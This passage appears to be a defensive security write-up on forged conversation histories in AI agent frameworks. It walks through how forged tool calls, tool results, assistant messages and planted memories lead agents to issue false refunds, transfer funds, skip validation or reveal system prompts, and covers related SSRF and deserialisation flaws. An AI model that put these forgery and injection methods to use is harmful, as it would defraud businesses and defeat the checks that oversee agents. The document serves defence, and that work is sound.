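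Upgrading does not repair records from before the fix or add the approver's identity to new ones. Google's TypeScript sample has a reimbursement tool that, for amounts above 1,000 dollars, returns a message describing the payment as "approved by manager and processed", but the code checks only that `confirmed` is true. An employee who confirmed their own claim would get the same message, and anyone reading the log later would reasonably assume that a manager had approved it.

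### Where other frameworks keep the pending call

While a run is paused, the call awaiting approval has to be stored. A forger can do the most if the party that answers the approval request also stores the call, and much less if that party can send only a decision. Designs vary a good deal. *Human-in-the-Loop Tool Confirmation* describes the one from the model developer Mistral AI, and *Agent interrupts* describes the one in Genkit, Google's other agent framework.

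| Framework | Where the pending call waits | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI's hosted conversations | Mistral's server | call identifier and decision |
| LangGraph | the application's checkpoint store | conversation identifier and any value the developer chooses |
| ADK | session history | request identifier, decision and optional data |
| Genkit | session history | either a tool result, or the call itself for a restart |
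| Pydantic AI | message history, wherever the application keeps it | call identifier and decision, optionally with new arguments |
| AI SDK with the default `useChat` | the browser | the whole message list, including the call and the decision |

Mistral's hosted flow gives the sender the least to tamper with. The server pauses the tool call, and the application replies by identifying the call and confirming or denying it. If several calls are waiting, the application can answer them separately or together. A dishonest sender could still approve a call they shouldn't, but the reply has no field for changing the call's arguments, such as a payment amount.

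LangGraph, a framework for building agents as a graph of steps, also keeps the pending work in the application's own storage. Its `interrupt` function saves the state of the run, and the application later resumes the run with the conversation's identifier and a value. The developer's code decides what that value means, which might be a plain yes or an edited set of arguments. LangGraph's storage therefore protects the original call only if the code doesn't let the value overwrite it. When the run resumes, LangGraph repeats the paused step from its beginning, so a payment made earlier in that step would go out twice.

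In Pydantic AI, a developer marks a tool with `requires_approval`. When the model calls it, the run ends and hands the pending call to the application. To continue, the application starts a new run with the old message history and a decision for each call identifier. The decision may replace the arguments, which is useful when a manager wants to lower a refund. A customer can change little if the application stores the history on its server and builds the decision in its own code. But if the application takes the history back from a browser, the customer can edit the call before approving it.

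AI SDK's ordinary tool approvals start from that weaker position. In version 6, a tool can require approval through its `needsApproval` setting, and the web page records the person's answer in the assistant's message, next to the tool call. With the default `useChat` setup, the server's only record of both the model's request and the person's decision comes from the browser.

When a tool should run again, Genkit has whoever resumes the run send the call back, but it checks the call against the session history. The tool's name, identifier and input must match an earlier request. These are close to the checks that ADK lacked. The Go version checks only the model's most recent response, because identifiers are unique only within a single response. If it searched further back, a caller could present the arguments of an old, completed refund as those of the pending one.

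The Go version also lets a caller revise the input, as long as the original they report matches the history. In the shop, a customer who could resume the run could change a pending refund from 40 dollars to 4,000 and still pass the check. If callers must not change the input, the server has to reject revisions itself, as Genkit's documentation tells developers to do.

Matching also doesn't help when the approval and the action are separate tools. Genkit's Python sample has one tool that asks a person for approval and another that transfers money, and only the system prompt specifies their order. The model could call the approval tool for 500 dollars and then the transfer tool for 5,000. Both calls would be genuine, and the transfer tool never pauses, so Genkit would have no resumed call to check. The Go guide recommends keeping approval and execution in one tool, and its own transfer tool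 pauses before moving any money.

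## Forged tool results and assistant messages

A forger can also mislead the model instead of exploiting the framework's rules. The model then takes a normal turn, with the system prompt and every filter in place, but reads a false account of earlier events. The history might contain a tool result that no tool returned, an assistant message that the model never wrote, or a memory that an attacker planted in an earlier session. If the forgery works, the model writes the harmful tool call itself.

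### A false order lookup

Suppose the customer with the broken lamp first asks whether order 1042 has arrived. The agent looks up the order and answers, and the shop's page stores the conversation in the browser. Before asking for a refund, the customer changes a number in the stored lookup result from 40 to 4,000.

| No. | Role label | Who wrote it | What it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | user | the customer | text: a question about order 1042 |
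| 2 | assistant | the model | tool call `call_01`: `lookup_order`, order 1042 |
| 3 | tool | the dispatcher, with one number changed by the customer | result for `call_01`: delivered, 4,000 dollars paid |
| 4 | assistant | the model | text: the order has arrived |
| 5 | user | the customer | text: the lamp is broken, and the customer wants the money back |
| 6 | assistant | the model | tool call `call_02`: `issue_refund`, order 1042, 4,000 dollars |

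The model acted correctly on the information it had. A system prompt that forbids refunds larger than the original payment doesn't help, because the model reads the original payment amount from message 3.

The forger has less control here than with direct dispatch. The model might look up the order again or detect that the price is unusual for a lamp. A fixed limit of 100 dollars in the system prompt would now reach the model and would probably stop the refund. But the attack is harder to spot afterwards, because the model did make the call. If the shop requires approval, the manager receives a genuine request for 4,000 dollars, and her approval matches it in every field.

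Removing dangling tool calls does not stop this attack, because `call_01` has a result with a matching identifier and the browser's message list ends in an ordinary user message. The Strands Agents documentation includes a filter for tool calls at the end of the history, but warns that forged results elsewhere still reach the model.

### Facts under the tool label

According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, the tool label marks outside content that a model should use but never obey. That rule gives some protection against a delivery note with an instruction to refund 400 dollars. It doesn't protect against a forged result that reads "4,000 dollars paid", because the result contains no instruction to ignore, only a stated fact of the kind agents call tools to get.

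Models differ widely in how readily they accept false statements in their history. *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination* (2026) tested this by planting false statements from five fields of knowledge, varying their apparent source but not their content. The experiment covered ten cases and 22,500 conversation turns. The version closest to a forged tool result made the statement look like information from the system. Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite adopted it 68.2 percent of the time and GLM-4.5-Air 15.8 percent. GPT-5.4 Mini never adopted a false statement in 500 sessions, whatever its apparent source.

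The GPT-5.4 Mini result is good evidence that some recent models can resist a false history. But the test uses general-knowledge questions, and a model may have learned the answers in training. Training can't have covered what a customer paid for order 1042, so a model that scores zero on this test could still accept a false price for that order.

A forged result can also carry text designed to change the model's behaviour. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* tested this by giving an agent a web page to summarise that contained a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. The command alone worked in 0 to 2 percent of attempts on most models, and in 26 percent on gpt-oss-20b. Adding fabricated reasoning in the style of the model's own private thoughts raised success to between 56 and 70 percent on every model. In a chat version of the attack, absurd justifications worked about as well as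 plausible ones, at 60 and 63 percent, while rewriting the same argument in a different style cut success from 61 to 10 percent.

In the agent test, the text arrived inside a genuine tool result, as in any indirect prompt injection. Someone who can write to the history can insert the same text without first finding a page that the agent will read.

### Promises under the assistant label

A model generally treats text under the assistant label as its own earlier output and tends to stay consistent with it. If someone forges a message in which the assistant tells the customer that the shop has agreed to refund 4,000 dollars, the model may treat the decision as settled and issue the refund.

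In *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* (2025), Russinovich and Salem of Microsoft used this tendency to obtain content that models normally refuse to produce. They inserted an assistant message that discussed a forbidden subject and offered more detail, then accepted the offer in a user message. They tried 11 tasks, such as writing ransomware, on 18 models. Llama 3.1 8B completed all 11, GPT-4.5 nine and o1 six, while the two Llama 2 models completed none.

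These figures overstate how often a single attempt works, because each task had five attempts and needed only one success, although most tasks succeeded on the first try. Russinovich and Salem did not report results for the same requests without the false history, so their experiment shows that the attack works, but not how much the forged message contributes.

Kaya and colleagues (2025) tested forged messages on live websites in *When AI Meets the Web*. They examined 17 plugins that website owners use to add AI chatbots. Eight of them, used by about 8,000 sites, accepted the conversation history from the browser without checking it. The researchers chose one of these eight and, on 300 sites that used it, asked the chatbot to reveal its system prompt. A plain request succeeded on 1 percent of the sites, a request with a forged assistant message on 55 percent, and a request with a forged system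 message on 56 percent. The researchers reported the flaw in October 2024, and by December the plugin's developer had moved message handling to its own servers.

Kaya and colleagues also tested 11 models in a simulated shop chatbot, with ten runs for each combination of settings. In one test, the chatbot had a tool for sending notices about fixed topics to a fixed company channel, and the attacker's text told it to send a link to a different channel. Claude Sonnet 4 never did this in 30 runs when the text came in a user message, but did it in all 30 when the text came in a forged assistant message. OpenAI's models complied in about 1 percent of runs with the user message and 25 percent with the forged assistant message. Gemini models nearly always complied with either. All of these models are more than a year old, and the Claude result in particular may not hold for newer versions.

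*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) tested the same material as alternating user and assistant turns and as one long user message. The turns worked better, but the single message still worked much better than a direct request, so a good part of the effect comes from the content rather than the role labels.

Models also seem unlikely to believe false facts in forged assistant messages. In *Epistemic Policy Divergence*, Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite adopted 0.1 percent of false statements that appeared to come from its own earlier output, compared with 68.2 percent when they appeared to come from the system. The successful attacks may have worked because they used an offer or an instruction, which a model can continue without believing any new fact. If so, an attacker would do better to put a false price in a tool result and a false promise in an assistant message.

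### Memories from an earlier session

An attacker who plants a note in an agent's long-term memory can affect many conversations, and many people if customers share a memory store. The model treats the note as a record of something it learned or did before. Message formats often have no separate role for memories, so how much the model trusts the note depends on what the application adds, such as a heading that introduces a summary of past actions.

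In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) planted fake conversation history in an agent built on ElizaOS, a framework for agents that can trade cryptocurrency. They sent the agent a Discord message containing the fake history followed by a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered the question and saved the whole message. When a user on X later asked for a transfer, the agent retrieved the fake history and sent the funds to the attacker's address. The researchers ran this attack on a test network, where the currency has no value.

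They then built a benchmark with 135 multi-step cryptocurrency tasks and 564 attacks, and ran it on GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ordinary prompt injection almost never worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though the researchers had given the injections more persuasive wording than the planted memories. Planted memories still succeeded 55.1 percent of the time on the strongest model. Warnings in the system prompt, including an instruction to ask the user before any transaction, worked much better against prompt injection than against planted memories.

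Training helped more. Patlan and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, Qwen2.5 14B, on about 5,200 examples with and without planted memories. On 121 attacks against single-step tasks, the success rate fell from 85.1 to 1.7 percent, and the model became slightly better at its normal work. This is the most encouraging result for training as a defence, but the test closely resembled the training data. Many of the planted memories also contradicted the user's request, for example by changing which token to buy, so the model could learn to follow the request instead of the memory. The false price of the lamp, by contrast, contradicts nothing the customer or the shop has asked for.

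An attacker may not need write access to the memory store. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) describes an attack that uses only ordinary queries. The attacker adds reasoning steps to a question so that the agent writes a false connection into its answer and saves that answer to memory. Over several queries, the attacker shortens the added text until little of it remains. Because the agent wrote the saved entry itself, a signature proving that the agent wrote it would be valid.

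Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, forged records of work that an agent had supposedly finished. One target was a medical-records agent that had to validate patient data before importing it. According to the false entries, another system had already validated the data, and later entries cited earlier ones as precedent. None contained an instruction to skip anything. In 50 trials on each of three models (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B), the agent imported the data without validation every time. The researchers counted a trial as a successful attack only if the same agent behaved safely with an empty memory.

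The attack was less reliable when the agent had other evidence. With GPT-4o mini, it succeeded in 52 percent of trials on a question-answering agent with two retrieved passages, and in 48 percent on a shopping agent with three product listings. A refund agent with only one lookup result is closer to the medical case.

The forged entries also named the agent as their source and carried a "verified" trust label. Like a role label, these fields can't be trusted if an attacker can fill them in. Karamchandani and colleagues built a five-layer defence, and removing the layer that checks the declared source did not affect its performance against this attack. The protection came from a layer that looked for wording and structure typical of forged records. With all five layers, the attack's success rate fell to between 0 and 6 percent, with no false alarms on 326 genuine entries. But the defence gave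 little protection against an attacker who knew its patterns and reworded the entries to avoid them.

### What instruction-hierarchy training covers

Developers also train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of whose instructions take priority when they conflict. Wallace and colleagues first proposed it in 2024, according to *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026). They placed system instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything in a tool's output. A more recent benchmark tests rankings with up to 12 levels.

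This training works well on the problem it was built for. In *IH-Challenge*, an OpenAI project, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5 mini on conflicting instructions. The model's average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent, and unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6 to 0.7 percent. A model trained this way should be better at ignoring a delivery note that tells it to refund 400 dollars.

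The false lookup, however, creates no conflict for the hierarchy to resolve. The shop wants correct refunds, the customer wants a refund, and message 3 contains no instruction, so a model that followed the hierarchy perfectly would still pay out 4,000 dollars.

Forged assistant and system messages cause a different problem, because the training relies on correct role labels. Kaya and colleagues point out that the training examples show users trying to override system instructions from the user role. A forger who can change the label can give the same words a higher rank, where the model has not been trained to resist them. Guo and colleagues describe a ranking of system, developer, user and tool instructions that does not include the model's own earlier messages.

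The training is still useful. In the chatbot experiments, attacks through the user role were generally the least successful, and they are the only direct attacks possible when an application lets callers write only user messages.

### Whether a model can recognise a forgery

A model that sees only the conversation history cannot distinguish a forged history from a genuine one with exactly the same bytes, because the same input gives the same probabilities for every possible reply. Better training doesn't help, since it changes those probabilities equally for both histories. A model can detect a forgery only when something in it looks different from what a genuine record would contain.

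In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested how well models notice such differences in assistant messages. They asked models about everyday preferences, such as whether they prefer indie or blockbuster games, and kept the questions that a model always answered the same way. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice into the assistant's side of the conversation. When asked whether anyone had inserted text, Claude Opus 4.5 detected it in 9 to 35 percent of these cases, depending on the method, with no false alarms. It often returned to its usual preference without identifying the text as foreign.

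A second experiment used 2,772 items based on existing conversations, some with an assistant turn replaced. When the 14 models tested were asked to tell original turns from replacements, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, scoring 0.80 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But when the models were just told to continue the conversation, only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever remarked on a replaced turn, and they rarely did so. Deployed agents work under the second condition, since nobody asks them to check their earlier turns.

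Wang and colleagues found that detection depended heavily on style and formatting. In one case, their software had left hidden tags in some messages, and removing the tags changed the results substantially. Models also had more trouble detecting text that imitated their own responses. A tool result offers even fewer such clues. A payment system's output has a fixed format, and the customer who edited message 3 changed only one number.

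A model can still doubt a result because it seems implausible. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), on a July 2026 security incident at the UK AI Security Institute, includes a test that gave models simulated tool results in cybersecurity challenges. GPT-6 Astra usually stated in its reasoning that the results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24 percent of samples, and the other models in fewer than 10 percent.

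Astra's result suggests that the newest models can be far more suspicious than those in most of the experiments above. But a whole simulated environment probably contains many more clues than a single altered price. The test also used only simulated results, so it can't show how often Astra would treat real ones as fake, and a support agent that regularly rejected genuine order records would be of little use to the shop.

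### Checks outside the model

Filters that search for suspicious text have a similar problem with false alarms. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026) compared eight families of defence over 3,249 sessions. The standard pattern-based filters flagged 35 to 50 percent of harmless sessions. A design that separated instructions from other content by source raised no false alarms, and models using it adopted at most 1.2 percent of the false statements. In an exploratory test, however, instructions reworded to avoid the design's patterns succeeded in 47.7 to 49.5 percent of cases, about as often as with no defence.

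Altered records were easier to catch. Comparing the stored history with a digital fingerprint from the previous turn detected all 126 alterations for each model, again with no false alarms. But Giovanny and colleagues stress that a match proves only that the history is the one the system stored. If the shop's server had saved the browser's list containing the false price, that price would pass the check.

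For chatbots that use tools, Kaya and colleagues found that stricter system prompts did not reliably prevent misuse and sometimes increased it. Rewriting the instructions for each tool worked better. Rules such as sending notices only to a preset channel cut the success of their attacks by 40 to 75 percent. These rules still depend on the model following them, and they help only when the developer can say in advance which arguments are acceptable.

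The shop can avoid relying on message 3 by having `issue_refund` read the payment record when it runs. The false price then has no effect, even if the model treats it as true. This works for any fact the shop keeps in another system, but not for a promise that exists only in the conversation, such as an extra 20 dollars as an apology for the broken lamp. To honour real promises and reject forged ones, the shop would need to record each promise it makes somewhere the customer can't edit.

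## Files, links and serialised objects in history

A message history can make a server do harm even when it contains no forged tool calls or false statements. If the customer attaches a photo of the broken lamp, the message may contain a link to the photo or the identifier of a stored file. The framework or the model's provider has to fetch the content before the model can read it, and does so from inside the shop's network or with the shop's credentials. A saved history can also contain instructions for rebuilding the program objects it came from, and following those instructions can run code.

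### Links that the server fetches

Pydantic AI either passes a link to the model's provider or downloads the file itself, depending on the model and the type of file. For a long time it did not check where a link pointed before downloading. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2980* (2026), which covers the flaw CVE-2026-25580, an attacker could put an internal address in the message history and the server would send a request to it, an attack known as server-side request forgery (SSRF). The flaw was disclosed on 6 February 2026, according to GitLab's advisory *CVE-2026-25580* (2026).

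The attack is dangerous because the server may be able to reach systems that the customer can't. For example, a firewall may block the customer from the shop's stock database but allow requests from the shop's own servers. A rented cloud server can usually also reach a metadata endpoint, an internal address that provides information about the machine, often including temporary credentials for the cloud account. The downloaded content becomes part of the model's input, so the attacker could presumably ask the model to repeat it. Even if the model refused, the server would already have made the request.

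The attacker also chose the file type, which mattered because Pydantic AI downloaded different types for different models. It fetched audio and documents for OpenAI's chat models, only plain-text documents for Anthropic's models, and almost every type for one of Google's interfaces.

This problem affected only applications that accept messages from outsiders, such as those using Pydantic AI's built-in web chat or its adapters for AI SDK and AG-UI. The outsider didn't have to forge anything, because attachments belong in ordinary user messages. A server that accepts only the newest user message and loads earlier messages from its own storage keeps out forged tool calls, but it would still have fetched the link. Pydantic AI's filter for dangling tool calls wouldn't have removed the link either.

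The fixed version accepts only web addresses, looks up the host name before making the request, and rejects private and internal IP addresses. It repeats the check whenever a site redirects the download. The early lookup guards against DNS rebinding, in which an attacker's domain name points to a harmless IP address during the check and an internal one during the download.

For teams that can't upgrade, OSV includes a filter that removes attachments with private addresses from the history. It gives less protection than the upgrade because it checks the address once and doesn't control the later download. An attacker could still use a domain name whose address changes between the check and the download, or a public page that redirects to an internal one.

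#### Two ways around the fix

Some applications have good reasons to fetch internal files, so the fix included an `allow-local` option that permits private addresses. Pydantic promised that metadata endpoints would stay blocked even with this option on, but the block failed twice. IPv6, the newer internet address format, has several ways to wrap an older IPv4 address. The blocklist recognised the metadata address in its usual form but missed some of the wrapped forms, which certain networks deliver to the same place.

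OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2982* (2026) describes the earlier bypass, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-48782* (2026) describes further address forms that the repair missed. According to *CVE-2026-48782* from Corgea, a code-security company, the later repair makes Pydantic AI extract the IPv4 address from every standardised wrapper before checking it.

Few applications were exposed to either bypass. An application was vulnerable only if its developer turned on `allow-local` for a link that an outsider could influence, which Pydantic AI's own chat adapters never do. The later bypass also needed an unusual network setup that a standard cloud server doesn't have.

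### Files that only the server should open

A message can name a file that the application has already stored with its model provider or in cloud storage, instead of giving a link. In Pydantic AI, this reference is an `UploadedFile`. The server passes it to the provider, which opens the file with the server's own credentials.

Suppose the shop stores its invoices under names like `invoice-1042.pdf`. A customer attaches a reference to `invoice-1043.pdf` and asks for a summary. The provider receives a valid request from the shop and opens the file, and the customer reads somebody else's invoice. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3693* (2026) describes this flaw, CVE-2026-54249, in Pydantic AI. The library's adapters checked ordinary links against a list of permitted address types but forwarded file references without checking them.

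This flaw has a lower severity score than the original link flaw mainly because the attacker has to supply a valid file identifier. How hard that is depends on the application. A long random identifier is very hard to guess, but a name built from an order number can be guessed in a few tries. *CVE-2026-54249*, from Docker's vulnerability-scanning service, Docker Scout, shows that NIST, GitHub and Red Hat all classify the flaw as SSRF. The label is not an exact fit, since the attacker benefits more from the server's credentials than from its place in the network.

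Pydantic's fix checks file references from clients the same way it checks links. Teams on older versions can strip the references from incoming messages. But checking the type of address can't establish whose file it is. If the shop wants customers to be able to refer back to photos they uploaded earlier, its own code has to record who uploaded each photo and check that the same person is asking for it.

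### Test sessions that run code

Developers also save agent sessions so they can replay them as tests. Google's *ADK CLI documentation* describes the `adk test` command, which runs the Python testing tool pytest on JSON files of agent tests. Google also supplies `adk web`, a development server for trying agents in a browser.

On 9 September 2026, Google disclosed that a crafted test session could make `adk web` run an attacker's code. According to Lutra Security's *Remote Code Execution in Google ADK for Python* (2026), a copy of the record for CVE-2026-79696, the attacker didn't have to log in, but pytest had to be present on the machine. This is worse in one respect than a forged tool call, because injected code can do whatever the server process can do and isn't limited to the tools that the developer gave the agent.

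In its record, Google doesn't explain how replaying a session leads to running code. The title attributes the flaw to an "Incomplete Standard Library Denylist", and Google classifies the weakness as an incomplete list of disallowed inputs. ADK therefore seems to have blocked dangerous parts of Python's standard library by name and missed at least one.

The flaw has the maximum severity score of 10, which assumes that attackers can reach the server. By default they can't, because `adk web` accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. Google warns that the server has no authentication and that developers should not expose it to untrusted networks. Even so, ADK's deployment commands have an option to include the web interface, and the CVE record lists two of Google's cloud hosting services among the vulnerable environments. A developer who put the interface online for a quick demonstration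 could easily have made the attack possible, provided pytest also behaved as the attack required.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-4810* (April 2026) describes an earlier ADK flaw that also let an outsider run code on a server without logging in, partly because authentication was missing. *CVE 2026 79696 remote code execution in google adk for python*, a page from HOL, which sells agent security software, did not mark the September flaw as known to be exploited when HOL last checked its sources on 24 October 2026.

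### Saved objects that run code when loaded

To save a conversation, a program serialises it, turning the objects in its memory into text or bytes. To continue the conversation later, it deserialises the saved form. This is fairly safe when the saved form contains only data, such as text and numbers. But some formats also record which kind of object to rebuild, and rebuilding an object means running code. An attacker who can influence that part of the record can attack the program when it loads the history.

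#### LangChain's marker

LangChain, a widely used library for building applications on language models, marks its own saved objects with a key named `lc`. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) describes a flaw, disclosed on 23 December 2025, in how LangChain saved outside data that contained the same key. The saving functions did not escape this data (label it as ordinary data), so LangChain treated it as one of its own objects when loading it.

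According to LangChain's advisory, which Corgea's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* reproduces, the loader could copy a secret, such as an API key, from the server's environment variables into the loaded data. It could also create objects from LangChain's own packages with arguments chosen by the attacker, and some of those objects open files or network connections when created.

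The advisory lists LangChain's message-history component among the vulnerable parts, but the most common attack is through the model's replies. An attacker uses prompt injection to influence extra fields in a reply. The application itself then saves and reloads those fields, so blocking outsiders' access to the history store doesn't prevent the attack.

Red Hat's *CVE-2025-68664* rates the flaw critical for the company's products and says it allows arbitrary code execution. LangChain's advisory doesn't claim that the flaw allows code execution, and its worked example only leaks an API key. But it also warns that Jinja2 text templates can run arbitrary Python code, and the fix blocks those templates by default. Red Hat's description is therefore plausible, even though LangChain didn't demonstrate it.

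The fix also changed how LangChain loads records, in addition to escaping the marker. By default, LangChain now rebuilds only its core objects and does not read secrets from environment variables.

#### LangGraph's fallback format

LangGraph's flaw affected the checkpoints where it stores paused runs, including calls awaiting approval. The flaw was disclosed on 5 November 2025, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-64439* (2025). According to LangGraph's explanation, reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-64439*, LangGraph normally saved checkpoints in msgpack, a compact format, but switched to a JSON mode when the text contained certain invalid characters. When it loaded a record in that mode, it could call any Python function the record named.

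The attacker therefore first had to get the application to save a malicious record in the JSON mode. The code then ran when the application next loaded the checkpoint, which in a chat could happen as soon as the attacker sent another message.

An application was vulnerable if it used the default serialiser and let outside data into its checkpoints. Many chat applications do both, but the attack also requires the malicious record to reach storage as structured data. If the shop stored the customer's words as a plain string, they would probably load as a string. The fix limits the loader to objects that the developer has approved and phases out saving in the JSON mode.

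#### Old ADK databases

ADK has a related risk when developers move old session databases to the current format. The migration command has a flag, `--allow-unsafe-unpickling`, which Google intends for "trusted legacy session databases". Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and loading a malicious pickle can run code. Anyone who could write to the old database might therefore be able to run code on the machine running the migration. Before using the flag, a team should find out who has ever had write access to the database, since a harmful record could have been there for years.

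### Versions to upgrade

| Flaw | Vulnerable versions | Fixed in | Severity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pydantic AI, unchecked links (CVE-2026-25580) | 0.0.26 to 1.55.0 | 1.56.0 | 8.6 | OSV |
| Pydantic AI, earlier bypass (CVE-2026-46678) | 1.56.0 to 1.98.0 | 1.99.0 | 6.8 | OSV |
| Pydantic AI, later bypass (CVE-2026-48782) | from 1.56.0 and from 2.0.0b1 | 1.102.0 and 2.0.0b3 | 6.8 | GitLab |
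| Pydantic AI, file references (CVE-2026-54249) | 1.65.0 to 1.105.0, and 2.0.0b1 to 2.0.0b5 | 1.106.0 and 2.0.0b6 | 6.8 | OSV |
| ADK for Python, test sessions (CVE-2026-79696) | 2.0.0 to 2.6.0 | 2.7.0 | 10 | Lutra Security |
| LangChain core (CVE-2025-68664) | before 0.3.81, and from 1.0.0 | 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 | 9.3 | GitLab |
| LangGraph checkpoint library (CVE-2025-64439) | before 3.0.0 | 3.0.0 | 7.4 | Docker Scout |

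The ADK and LangGraph scores use version 4.0 of the scoring system and the others use version 3.1, so small differences between the two groups mean little.

An upgrade that fixes one flaw doesn't necessarily fix others. Upgrading Pydantic AI from 1.50.0 to 1.70.0 fixed the link flaw but introduced the file-reference flaw, which first appeared in 1.65.0. ADK 2.5.0 fixed the forged approvals, but `adk web` stayed vulnerable until 2.7.0.

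The faulty serialiser was the default for all of LangGraph's checkpoint storage, although OSV's *CVE-2025-64439* (2025) describes the flaw as part of LangGraph's SQLite storage, in versions up to 2.1.2. A team using another database should therefore also check its version of `langgraph-checkpoint`.

### Checks that don't depend on the author

Like a forged tool call, these records succeed because they have the right form and the software acts on them without checking where their contents came from. But most are easier to stop, because something in the record itself is wrong. A customer's attachment should never point to the shop's metadata endpoint, whoever wrote the message, so the server can reject it by checking the address. A forged call for a 40-dollar refund has no such visible error. File references fall in between, because the server can check them only if it knows who is asking.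 Invoice 1043, for example, should be available only to the customer who placed that order.

Address checks and safe parsers work much better with an allowlist, which names what to accept, than with a denylist, which names what to forbid. Both Pydantic AI bypasses and the ADK flaw came from gaps in denylists. A developer will probably notice a gap in an allowlist within a day because it blocks something legitimate, whereas a gap in a denylist causes no trouble until somebody exploits it. If the shop's customers attach photos only through its own upload page, the server can accept links only to that page's host and apply the same rule to redirects, without having to recognise the many ways of writing an internal address.

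For saved conversations, the equivalent is a parser that loads messages as plain data and never calls a function named in them. Such a parser would have prevented the LangGraph flaw, but it would still load a forged refund call without an error, because the call is a valid message.

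## Removing tool calls from untrusted history

A forged refund call has a valid form, so an application that accepts history from outsiders needs a rule for handling tool calls. It can refuse any request that contains one, or remove the dangerous calls and run the agent on the rest. Removing them, known as sanitising, is usually the quickest fix because the framework doesn't have to change, but a small mistake in the filter can let a forged call run.

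### Four policies

From strictest to loosest, an application can:

1. accept only a text string from the caller
2. reject any request that contains a tool call
3. strip tool calls from the tail
4. keep only the tool calls that have a matching result.

The table applies each policy to eight requests that the shop's support agent might receive.

| What the caller sends | Text only | Reject tool calls | Strip the tail | Keep matched calls |
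|---|---|---|---|---|
| A typed question | accepted | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| A question with a photo of the lamp | refused | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| A whole conversation with a finished order lookup | refused | refused | accepted | accepted |
| The same conversation with a false price in the lookup result | refused | refused | accepted | accepted |
| A false promise in an assistant message | refused | accepted | accepted | accepted |
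| A genuine refund call awaiting approval | refused | refused | call removed | call removed, unless the filter makes an exception for approvals |
| A forged refund call at the end | refused | refused | call removed | call removed |
| A forged refund call at the end, with a forged result placed before it | refused | refused | call removed | call kept, unless the filter checks the order |

#### Text only

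When callers can send only a string, the server writes the user message itself and loads everything else from its own storage, so callers can't forge tool calls, results, approvals or assistant messages. But the application has to store the history, and it needs separate routes for photos, approvals and the results of tools that run in the browser. That extra work seems reasonable for a support chat.

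A string can still imitate a conversation. Open-weight models use special tokens to mark where each turn begins. According to Pydantic's *Messages and chat history*, many hosting services treat them as real markers even when a user typed them. Pydantic AI breaks up the tokens with an invisible character before sending the text. In Pydantic's tests, this stopped forged turns on most runs of Qwen 3.8, GLM 5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, but made no measurable difference on four other models, including Llama 3.3. The imitation can mislead the model, but it can't cause direct dispatch, because the framework has stored it as text.

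Pydantic AI's adapters also offer a less restrictive setting, `manage_message_history='server'`. The application supplies the stored history, and the adapter takes only the messages that follow the last assistant reply in the browser's list. According to Pydantic, the adapter keeps a tool result from the browser only if the stored history ends with a call still waiting for it. If the browser sends an approval that answers no waiting call, the adapter rejects the whole request. Customers can then attach photos and use browser tools, but they can't write assistant messages or tool calls. If they edit one of their own earlier messages, the adapter cuts the stored history just before that message and the agent answers the new version. Developers have to turn this setting on, since the adapter uses the browser's list as the conversation by default.

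#### Reject tool calls

trackr.live publishes a short function that raises an error if it finds a tool call anywhere in the caller's messages. The function doesn't need to work out which message is last, so it can't get the position wrong. It also stops the request with an error that somebody can investigate, whereas a filter that removes the call may leave no trace.

Rejecting any history that contains tool calls doesn't work when the client holds the history. Once the agent has looked up order 1042, the browser's message list contains a genuine tool call, so the server would refuse the customer's next question. The policy also breaks inline functions, which is why AWS's fix for AgentCore rejects tool calls only in the final message.

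#### Strip the tail

Removing tool calls only from the end of the history lets customers with finished lookups continue their conversations. But it interferes with resuming interrupted work, because a genuine call left by a crash or a pause is in the same position as a forged one. Frameworks deliberately support such calls. For example, the release notes in NewReleases' *pypi pydantic-ai 0.7.2* list running pending tool calls at the end of a history as a new feature.

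Stripping a genuine call often does no harm beyond an extra model turn, in which the model writes the call again. Stripping a payment call is riskier. If the server crashed after sending a refund but before recording the result, the call is the only sign in the history that the refund might have gone out. Without it, the model would probably issue a second refund.

#### Keep matched calls

The loosest policy removes every tool call without a result, wherever it is in the history. It can remove calls that tail stripping misses. For example, if one reply contains two calls and only one has a result, the last message is a tool result, so a tail filter removes nothing even though the other call still has no result.

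A caller can bypass a filter that only compares identifiers, because the caller writes both the call and the result. A forger can put a refund call at the end of the history and a made-up result with the same identifier above it. The filter will keep the call, and Strands will then run it because its tail check doesn't look for results. The filter must therefore require each result to come after its call. Pydantic AI applies this rule when it repairs histories for model providers, treating a result placed before its call as if the call didn't exist.

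Applications that use human approvals can't remove every dangling call, since a call awaiting approval has no result yet. According to Pydantic's *Overview*, the adapters keep a dangling call if the run also receives a decision or an outside result for it. This is safe if the server itself recorded the manager's decision, but if the decision came from the same browser as the history, the customer could have forged both.

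### Checking that the caller sent a string

The text-only policy works only if the entry point checks that its `prompt` field is a string, not a list of content blocks. AgentCore Runtime can't make this check. AWS's *API InvokeAgentRuntime* defines the request body as up to 100 MB of binary data in a format that depends on the agent, so only the agent's own code can require `prompt` to be text.

The fix that trackr.live recommends takes a couple of lines. In outline:

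```
prompt = payload.get("prompt")
if not isinstance(prompt, str) or not prompt.strip():
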